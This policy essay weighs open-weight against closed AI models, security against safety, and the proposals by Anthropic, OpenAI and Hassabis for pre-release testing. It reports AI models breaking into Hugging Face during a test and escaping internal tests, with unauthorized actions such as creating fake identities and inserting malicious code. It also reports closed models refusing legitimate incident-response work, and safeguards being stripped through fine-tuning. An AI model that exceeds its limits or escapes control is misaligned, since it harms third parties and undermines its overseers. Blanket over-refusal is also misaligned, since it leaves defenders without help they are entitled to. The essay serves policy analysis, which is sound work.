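After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face's security staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to leading closed models through the providers' commercial services. The requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails, which filter out dangerous requests, blocked them. Hugging Face wrote that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

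The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. No attacker data or credentials left the company's systems. Hugging Face did not at first name the closed models, but later said they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", as Fortune reported.

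Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack when it published its account on 16 July. OpenAI took responsibility the following week. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) could then describe a Chinese open model helping an American company deal with an attack by an American model. The story suited advocates of open models very well, and they used it at once.

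Advocates also overstated the open model's role in stopping the attack on Hugging Face. Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) tells policymakers that the defenders analysed the attack and fixed the problem "only because of their access to open models". Nvidia wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and contain it. Hugging Face's own account gives the model a smaller role. Its existing monitoring, which also used language models, detected the intrusion, and its engineers ended it by closing the weakness, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. The open model sped up the analysis, which would otherwise have taken days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an emergency, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on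 hosted models".

The case is good evidence for the limited claim that a company under attack can need a model that does not refuse to read attack commands, and that an open-weight model can meet that need. But looser rules for trusted customers could also have met much of it. After the incident, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Trusted access solves the problem of refusals if the company joins before it needs help. It does not remove Hugging Face's other reason for using its own machines, since a customer of a closed model still has to send stolen credentials and attack data to an outside supplier.

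### From AI safety to cyber defence

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announced the alliance's launch, also has "AI Safety and Security" in its headline, but the text is almost entirely about protecting software and networks. Members contribute tools such as a system for verifying the identity of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by using other software), a file format for model weights that cannot carry hidden code, and a scanner that looks for exploitable bugs. In August participants proposed a working group called SAFE, short for Shared AI Findings Exchange. Despite its name, the group is about security. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that organisations would use it to learn in confidence from each other's AI security incidents.

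The Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation in September, with the stated aim of helping organisations inspect, audit and secure AI systems, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). OpenAI and Google had signed the July letter, but neither they nor Anthropic were among the Alliance's founding members. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* described the three as the labs most identified with closed frontier models.

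Nvidia says, "Real AI safety and security depend on the full agent stack", meaning that they depend on the permissions, logs, guardrails and other software around a model, and not only on whether its weights are open or closed. Stevenson thought the word "real" was often a sign of a persuasive definition, and it is here. The definition is reasonable, and close to Dobbe's view that safety belongs to a whole system. But it weakens the claim that openness brings safety, because open and closed models can both have good or bad permissions and logs.

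Some conclusions about cyber defence do carry over to AI safety. Safety, as used here, includes freedom from intentional harm, so it covers protecting people against AI-driven break-ins. Limits on what an agent may do can also prevent accidents when there is no attacker. The tools Nvidia contributed are supposed to make agents' behaviour easier to test and trace, which would help against both attacks and accidents.

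But a model can be useful for defence without being harmless. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face because it would work through attack commands that the closed services refused to handle, and this would also help someone preparing an attack. What happened at Hugging Face also has no bearing on biased hiring software or on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. When Nvidia asks policymakers who "grapple with AI safety" to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", it asks them to settle all of these questions with evidence only about usefulness for defence.

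Openness may affect the risk of people losing control of an AI system less than either side supposes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave this risk out of their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group.

### Examining a model and repairing it

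Wider access does help researchers. Some studies of how models work internally require the weights, not just a chat window. Testers can also practise attacks on an open model with the same tools that real attackers would use. Bengio and colleagues conclude that having more examiners makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws.

The comparison with open-source software fails because faults in a model are harder to repair. A programmer who finds a bug can usually identify the faulty lines, change them and check that the fault has gone. An examiner can show that a particular request makes a model produce a dangerous answer, but can rarely trace the answer to particular weights, which nobody wrote by hand. Most developers of open-weight models also keep their training data and code private, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model without the fault, even if they could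 afford to.

Developers can train a model further so that it refuses dangerous requests or seems to forget dangerous facts. According to Tse and colleagues, such "unlearning" has tended to hide the knowledge without removing it. In one case, researchers reversed the unlearning by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

When a developer fixes an open model, users get the fix only if they choose to install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the previous version for everyone. It could not do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

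Outdated copies of open-source programs also stay in use after a fault is repaired, and millions of computers run them. However, most people who use a faulty program want the repaired version because the fault endangers them, while someone using a model to plan an attack has good reason to keep the old one. Having many people examine an open model can therefore protect honest users from its faults, but can do much less to stop people who misuse it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that attackers may learn from an open model how to get around the safeguards of similar closed models.

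Dishonest users can also remove the safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can easily switch off filters that run alongside a model. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on new examples, can remove its tendency to refuse. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes are enough. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and someone with little skill can download one.

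Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness whenever their owners let customers fine-tune them. Researchers broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. He concludes that restricting access to weights addresses only one source of the problem. He is right, though OpenAI can at least inspect what its customers train on and close their accounts.

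A more promising defence is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, because a model can't be prompted to reproduce what it never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report that one team filtered its data using less than 1 per cent of the computing that training required, though it also discarded many harmless documents. But filtering failed when OpenAI tried a version of it on gpt-oss, and it offers no protection when users give the model the dangerous information themselves.

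Filtering also seems to work better for biology than for hacking. Casper and colleagues say it can sharply reduce what a model knows about biological weapons, but leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the skills overlap so much. If it can't, developers who want to give defenders a useful open model will have to give attackers one as well.

### When closed models fail

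The signatories are right that closed models are not safe by default. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have the weights without any of the precautions a developer might take before a deliberate release.

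However, the risk of theft shows only that a closed model may end up as exposed as an open one. To conclude that open models are safer, an advocate would have to argue that theft is so likely that secrecy gives almost no protection, which is more or less what Zuckerberg said in 2024. Even then, a stolen model goes first to a government or gang capable of the theft, which may keep it to itself, while a published model reaches everyone at once, including people who could never have stolen it.

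The claim that closed models fail in ways outsiders cannot detect is partly true. Outsiders did notice GPT-4o's flattery, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, because both showed up in behaviour. Outsiders are less likely to find a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, or one inside a model that the company has not released. Access to the weights would help with some of these faults, but it need not be public. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can give auditors full access before a release.

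### Attackers and defenders

In the statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei disputed the letter's claims about defenders. He rejected the idea that broad access to capabilities "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", and thought the opposite at least as likely. The signatories had written that open models broaden defensive capability, but had not compared defenders with attackers. Their argument still depends on the stronger claim that Amodei disputed, because broader defensive capability will not make anyone safer if attackers gain more than defenders.

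He argues, for example, that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* objects to the letter on the same grounds. Advanced AI could speed up work on a vaccine, but many people would die while waiting for it.

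This is a strong objection to the letter's general conclusion, but it doesn't apply to the letter's claim about networks. A software company can sometimes write a fix in hours and send it to every customer, but nobody can fix weaknesses in the human immune system that quickly. The signatories mention only "cybersecurity attackers" when they say that defenders need comparable models, then draw a conclusion about AI safety as a whole.

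The size of the biological danger is uncertain. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and the best models came within five points of the estimated level of human experts. But OpenAI reported that versions it had fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. Bengio and colleagues add that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex laboratory work as serious obstacles for novices.

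Researchers disagree even about networks, where the letter's case is strongest. Zhang repeats the familiar point that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to guard every entrance. He adds that defenders can't fully trust unreliable AI tools with the systems that most need protection, and he cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term. Bengio and colleagues consider the balance uncertain. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, and defenders can use that ability to repair software before anyone attacks it. They say policy can change the balance. Defenders are slow to adopt AI tools partly because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, whereas attackers don't need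 one.

Part of this evidence is now out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. Five months later, Hugging Face reported such an attack. So the first step in the letter's argument, that attackers have advanced AI, is now hard to deny.

It is harder to judge how much open releases add to attackers' capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder. This is a problem for the claim that open models greatly help defenders and barely help attackers. Models that are good enough for serious defence despite the lag are probably good enough for serious attacks, and if the lag makes them harmless, defenders will want closed models. The problem is smaller for tasks such as reading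 logs, where Hugging Face needed a competent model that would not refuse the work, but not necessarily the best one.

Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest open models take substantial computing and expertise to run and fine-tune, so they expect the danger of misuse to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. By the same reasoning, the first defenders to benefit are well-resourced companies like those that signed the letter. A small hospital would have to rent such a model from someone else.

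The letter's argument is strongest for models already in circulation. Nobody can take GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 back from attackers, so a rule that kept American companies from using them would mostly take them away from defenders. Amodei likewise wrote that banning US businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Gomes expects restrictions to push users towards unsupervised channels. His evidence about smuggled chips and employees who use prohibited chatbots at work makes this plausible but doesn't measure the effect for open weights.

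The decision is different for a model whose weights haven't been published, because withholding it still keeps it from attackers. Amodei wants testing before release to settle whether such a model helps attackers more than defenders. Tests can show much of what a model can do, but not how fast hospitals or software companies would respond, which also affects the balance between attackers and defenders. Tse and colleagues therefore include a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm among the factors that should decide how capable an open model may be. They recommend stricter limits for open models than for closed ones because a single release reaches every kind of attacker at once.

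Z.ai followed some of this advice itself. Citing the danger of misuse, it first gave vetted security partners controlled access to evaluate GLM-5.3, a newer model than the one Hugging Face had used. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Some defenders could therefore work with the model before any attacker could download it.

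## The claim that controlled access is safer

Once Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, it could no longer choose who used the model. Sellers of closed models keep that choice for as long as they run the model, and they argue that this makes their products safer. Anthropic has argued this at length, first in a policy framework of June 2026 and then in Amodei's statement of 27 July.

### Two dangers

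In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei describes two dangers that he says he has worried about for years. The main one is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than any in the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one. He writes that whether the weights are open is "irrelevant" to this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. He proposes chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

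The other danger is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will turn out to be badly aligned. Openness does matter here, because open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk", in Amodei's words. It is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. The safety case for controlled access therefore rests on this second danger alone. Amodei's argument does not support citing the race with China as a reason to restrict downloads.

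He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also admits that banning Chinese open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his aim.

### Why it matters that a release is permanent

A developer can undo a mistake in a closed model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but not in one whose weights are public. If somebody discovers a month after launch that a model gives usable help with making a pathogen, the developer of a closed model can end the public's exposure then, while the exposure from an open model lasts for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Since nobody can test a model for everything before launch, it makes sense to demand more certainty before a release that nobody can reverse.

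Mishcon de Reya criticises other parts of Anthropic's case but accepts that controlled access is safer. Its *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that a developer cannot limit how fast a model answers on someone else's hardware, or train the safeguards back into a copy it does not control. The history of OpenAI's gpt-oss supports this. OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025 for more safety tests, but people have since published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. As Özcan and colleagues note, each developer decides for itself whether to release a model.

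A closed model can be withdrawn, and that does not depend only on the company's goodwill. Export controls took Fable and Mythos offline in the summer of 2026 even though, according to Axios, Anthropic had been disputing the severity of a security vulnerability the White House had flagged.

Owners of closed models can also release an ability in stages. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of skill at cyberattack and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that field at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos at the same time, partly because of complaints that the earlier ones refused too much.

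Even with controlled access, a company can only partly reverse a model's mistakes, because it can't take back an attack program that the model has already written for someone. Controlled access also mostly delays the spread of dangerous abilities. Mishcon de Reya expects them to spread anyway, as thieves get better at stealing models and open alternatives improve. This may be right, but a delay can still help a lot if people use it, for instance to repair software before attackers have an equally good model. A delay of a few months would help less against a biological threat, against which Amodei himself expects defence to take years.

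### What "safe" means in this argument

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* sums up Amodei's objection to open weights as the loss of the ability to revoke access, update guardrails and prevent misuse. In this argument, a model counts as safer when its developer can still restrict, update or withdraw it. This defines safety by the company's control over the model, whereas the working definition concerns what happens to people.

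Control leads to safety only if the controller notices a harm, wants to stop it and is able to. The model Amodei fears most is one that a government trains in secret for its army, even though that model would be under perfect control.

A company that controls access to its models can also fail to notice a problem. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, and OpenAI was running them itself. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and did not identify the problem for around ten days. It could have stopped the models at any moment during that time, had it known. Mishcon de Reya concludes that safeguards at the vendor's boundary restrain only people who comply with them, since the attacking side had switched off its restrictions while the defenders were still dealing with theirs. This is too strong as a general rule, because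 the filter still obstructs a would-be poisoner with an ordinary account, who isn't compliant either.

### Testing before release

Amodei asks governments to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He says whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Anthropic's calls for testing predate the dispute over Kimi K3. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) called for outside tests of frontier systems. In June 2026 the company also called for governments to be able to stop releases. Amodei wrote in an essay that frontier models should be tested as cars, aeroplanes and drugs are, and that governments should ensure a model's release is "blocked or reversed" if it falls short, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block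 dangerous AI* (2026).

A test that treats open and closed models alike can still give very different results for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both want evaluators to judge a model as its developer deploys it, including its safeguards. If two models know equally well how to make a pathogen, the closed one can pass because a filter catches dangerous requests, while the open one fails because anyone who downloads it can remove the filter. The difference in results reflects a real difference in risk to the public, so the test is not rigged. But above some level of ability, it would block nearly every open release unless developers learn to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Amodei can sincerely oppose a ban on open weights as a category and still support a rule that would hold back the most capable open models one by one. He does think open models might be made safer, and mentions research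 on modular training by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio.

The result also depends heavily on how well evaluators judge filters. If they overrate them, closed models will pass that should have failed.

#### Three proposals

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) concluded that the three basically agreed on a rough framework. But their own documents show that they disagreed about who would have the final say. These are Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the blueprint in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and Hassabis's plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. CAISI, in the table, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for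 evaluating AI models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those of developers that train with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | The most capable ones, above a threshold still to be set | Those that reach benchmark scores which the new body sets and updates |
| Who tests | The developer, then an independent evaluator, and perhaps one day a government agency | CAISI | The new body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
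| Who decides on release | The developer, unless an agency or a court steps in | The developer | At first the developer; later a model would have to pass |
| Who pays | Partly the government or a shared fund | Taxpayers for CAISI, developers for their yearly audits | Mostly the industry |

Under OpenAI's blueprint, evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then release the model if it wished. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) replies that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not really a gatekeeper. The deadline rule would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should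 instead lead to a short extension. She grants that OpenAI's design prevents a single government censor from blocking a company's release, and that this is a legitimate aim.

The objection is strongest for open weights. If CAISI warns that a closed model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, public anger or a lawsuit may still make the company withdraw it, but a company cannot withdraw weights it has published. OpenAI's proposal is therefore weakest for open models, where Amodei's argument about permanence is strongest. OpenAI has said that open source belongs within a "national framework", but when Axios asked in July, it had not explained how that would work. Its plan to require accident reports would also leave open models largely exempt because, as Khan points out, a developer cannot observe what happens to weights it has given away.

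Anthropic sets out several options for the power to block in its framework, and suggests that governments might start with something lighter. To prevent abuse, it suggests that the agency might have to go to court for every remedy, or might be allowed to act only on listed violations and never on its own view of the risk. In that last version, the agency could treat a model as too dangerous only if the developer or the independent evaluator had said so, which makes the evaluator's judgment very important. The developer would normally hire the evaluator. Anthropic recognizes that companies may shop around for a lenient one, and proposes that agencies rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases.

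Hassabis modeled his proposal on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the SEC would also supervise the new body. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and a pass would become compulsory for the US market only after the tests had been shown to work. The body would write its early tests in consultation with the labs, then develop enough expertise to write its own and keep them secret from the labs. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of the open-source community. In a July interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

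Khan's warning about OpenAI's plan applies to this one too. Whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and the tested companies know most about how to define it. She would accept their advice but leave the final wording to a public body. Even an honest tester would have trouble testing for loss of control, which OpenAI and Anthropic both want tests to cover, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

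The US government's voluntary AI framework left out open models when it began in August but might later cover them, according to unnamed sources in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

#### What testing costs, and whom it would miss

Mishcon de Reya objects that a rich frontier lab can afford testing far more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei answers that less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt, and Hassabis says the same. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but does not want AI labs to set the thresholds for exemption alone.

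The exemption protects a small team only while it stays behind the frontier. Khan describes the audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up would meet just as it tried to enter the frontier tier. Their cost depends on how the requirements are designed. She notes that running the tests takes little computing compared with training a model, and that specialist staff are the larger expense. She adds that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself without first creating an industry of private assessors. If it did so and paid for them, the requirements would burden a newcomer much less.

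Exempting small companies also weakens the protection, because a pathogen recipe is just as dangerous when it comes from a company with modest revenue. In July Amodei spoke of all "sufficiently capable" models, but the June framework covers a developer only if it exceeds both the computing threshold and one of the two financial ones. A firm that built a highly capable model cheaply, perhaps by distillation, could publish the weights without any test. Anthropic concedes that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on abilities may make more sense over time. Mishcon de Reya also favours that approach. It reads recent work by the UK's AI Security Institute as showing that how close a model is to the frontier in dangerous skills matters more than whether its weights are open.

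Amodei argues against a ban on Chinese models on the grounds that some people would ignore it, but this objection also applies to a purely American test. Under Hassabis's plan, a closed foreign model that failed would lose its American customers. If an open-weight model failed, anyone could still download it for free from a server abroad, and the rule would reliably stop only law-abiding American firms from using it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and that "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks China might agree because it too would suffer from biological weapons made with AI. In the meantime, he counts on chip controls to hamper the training of models that US law cannot reach.

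Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is some evidence that a Chinese developer will evaluate a model before publishing it even if no American law requires it. But Z.ai set its own conditions and could have published at any time. Nobody knows whether it would accept an outside examiner with the power to block publication.

### Models that never leave the company

If a developer keeps a model for its own staff, customers can't misuse it, rivals can't collect its answers, and the developer can change it or switch it off at will. If safety meant only control by the developer, such a model would be about as safe as a model can be.

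In August 2026, Anthropic's latest risk report described a "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than its top public model and that the company had no plans to release. Staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, so caution was not necessarily why it held this one back. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

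A model like this can hurt outsiders in several ways. It can break out, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face, which was neither testing nor using them. If it has a hidden fault, the code and data it produces might carry the fault into models the company does release. It can also speed up the company's AI research, which Anthropic's framework lists as a separate risk because it could amplify other risks.

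Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also described similar escapes from their internal tests. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

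These episodes come from tests of hacking skill, where people want the model to attack something, so everyday use inside a company may be less dangerous than they suggest. But a developer has to test every strong model this way to find out whether it can be released. Mandatory testing would create more places where a model runs with weakened safeguards, so Anthropic wants evaluators with that access to meet strict security requirements.

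By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. It describes these models as hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Employees were weighing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger models. Outsiders can't check these fears because they have no access to the models. If the employees are right, though, keeping such a model internal would not make it safe. This goes beyond the argument in Amodei's July statement that a model becomes more dangerous when its developer gives up control of it.

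A law that requires testing only before release would not cover a company's best model if the company kept it for itself, and could make secrecy more attractive. Amodei's July statement mentions only testing before release, but Anthropic's June framework would also require a developer to publish a risk report every six months covering any substantially riskier models it uses internally. The outside evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models. OpenAI wants independent organisations to assess powerful internal models periodically. CAISI would first have to certify these organisations, and Khan points out that most of them do not exist yet. Hassabis would encourage labs to keep strong internal security and vet key staff, and would let the standards body coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

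The July break-in suggests that the reporting rules are too narrow. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks companies to report critical incidents involving "deployed models", which seems to leave out an unreleased model that escapes from its maker's own tests. Anthropic's framework defines a critical incident more precisely, but the attack on Hugging Face might not have met that definition, because nobody stole the models' weights, nobody died or was injured, and the models broke out during an evaluation of their ability to hack.

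## Security of the model, of the public and of the nation

Anthropic counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident, along with deaths and injuries. In debates over AI law, people use "security" to mean preventing such theft, preventing deaths, or keeping the United States ahead of China.

Security of the model means protecting an AI system against theft or tampering. An attacker might copy the weights, plant false examples in the training data or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Security of the public means protecting people against attacks that use AI, such as a break-in at a hospital or the making of a pathogen. Security of the nation, as companies and officials often use the phrase in this debate, means protecting a state's power against its rivals. Because power is relative, a state can become less secure in this sense when a rival improves, even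 if nobody attacks it.

A company can keep its model's weights perfectly secure and still endanger the public by selling an account to a fraudster. If foreign spies stole the best American model, they would breach its security and probably strengthen their own state. Whether they also put the public in more danger would depend on how they used the model.

### Accident and attack

Researchers usually distinguish safety from security by whether anyone intends harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff of Ohio State University, illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, which is a safety problem. Alice therefore adds a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to detect changes. Eve is a security problem because she alters the message on purpose, and she can defeat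 the checksum by calculating a new one to match. To stop her, Alice and Bob need a secret key. A tool that solves one kind of problem can thus fail completely on the other.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, put more weight on what needs protecting. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work tries to stop malicious outsiders from harming or exploiting the system. They note that negotiators treated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, with different rules for sharing information.

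They also give a practical reason for keeping the two apart. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from past failures, but an attacker looks for the weakest point and returns to it. A fault that ordinary users trigger once in a million requests may be a tolerable accident risk, yet someone who knows about it can trigger it every time. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can therefore substantially reduce accidental harm but do little to stop a determined attacker. A test result that supports a claim about ordinary users is very weak evidence about attackers.

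Some cases strain the distinction, such as jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model past its refusals. Critics of jailbreak research object that the bomb-making instructions people extract this way are naive and impractical, so nobody is in danger. Qi and colleagues answer that the system relied on the refusal, and it failed. By their account, a jailbreak can be a security failure even when it does no harm, and it also becomes a safety failure once the answer hurts someone. They admit that the attacker is not always an enemy. Some people provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

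The July break-in at Hugging Face is even harder to classify. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion with stolen credentials, which anyone would call a security incident. For OpenAI it was an accident during a test, and nobody there had meant to attack Hugging Face. A rule that sorts incidents by human intention would class this one as both a security incident and an accident.

Definitions of safety and security can also miss people who use open-weight models to do harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as resilience against attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Read strictly, neither definition covers someone who downloads a model that no longer refuses requests and asks it for help with a poison, because that person intends the harm and attacks no system. Lin and his colleagues would probably count the case as security, since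 they discuss malicious exploitation under that heading. The gap in the definitions is a reason to define security as protecting the public as well as AI systems.

### How governments moved from safety to security

Qi and colleagues worried that academics would call for "AI safety" rules, meaning them to include security, and that officials would read the phrase narrowly and leave security out. In 2025 two governments did nearly the opposite when they kept security but dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Two years earlier, the first of the eight principles in President Biden's executive order was that AI "must be safe and secure" (Federal Register, 2023).

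#### The British institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect a focus on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The government wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

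The announcement expressly removed only two subjects, bias and freedom of speech. In the same text, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If both were right, the old name was broader than the institute's work, and the new one corrected it. Kyle (2025) made much the same point to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that the new name "better reflects" the focus on serious risks.

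The new name does not match how researchers use the term. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, experts agree that AI security means protecting models from threats such as hacking and data poisoning. The institute's list covers threats to the public from criminals and terrorists who use AI, most of which were already part of AI safety in the broad sense. Risks with no attacker had no obvious place under the new name. Ten days later, ministers brought them back in a written statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users and promising to test models "open or closed". The AI Security Institute now gives its mission as providing governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, a mission broad enough to include accidents.

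Critics disagreed about what had been lost. Chris Sestito, head of the security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he was concerned that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue. He pointed out that it also covers keeping nuclear secrets out of models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was more concerned about the defence partnership. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), it took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier models in defence, where the institute thought their weaknesses could themselves endanger national security.

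Alongside the new name, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and for economic growth. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, and nothing in the press release suggests that it influenced the renaming. But in the same press release, the government said that the institute would examine frontier models and expressed hope of doing more business with a company that makes them.

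#### The American institute

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

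The list is open-ended, so it does not rule out work on models that escape control. But the statement never mentions that danger, or unfair decisions, and the condition that risks be "demonstrable" is awkward for loss of control, which nobody has yet seen. The statement does give CAISI tasks that have little to do with the danger of any particular model, such as assessing the state of international competition, helping ensure American dominance of AI standards, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI is also to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, which concerns model security but treats a rival state as the possible culprit. The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 in July 2026 fitted this remit well.

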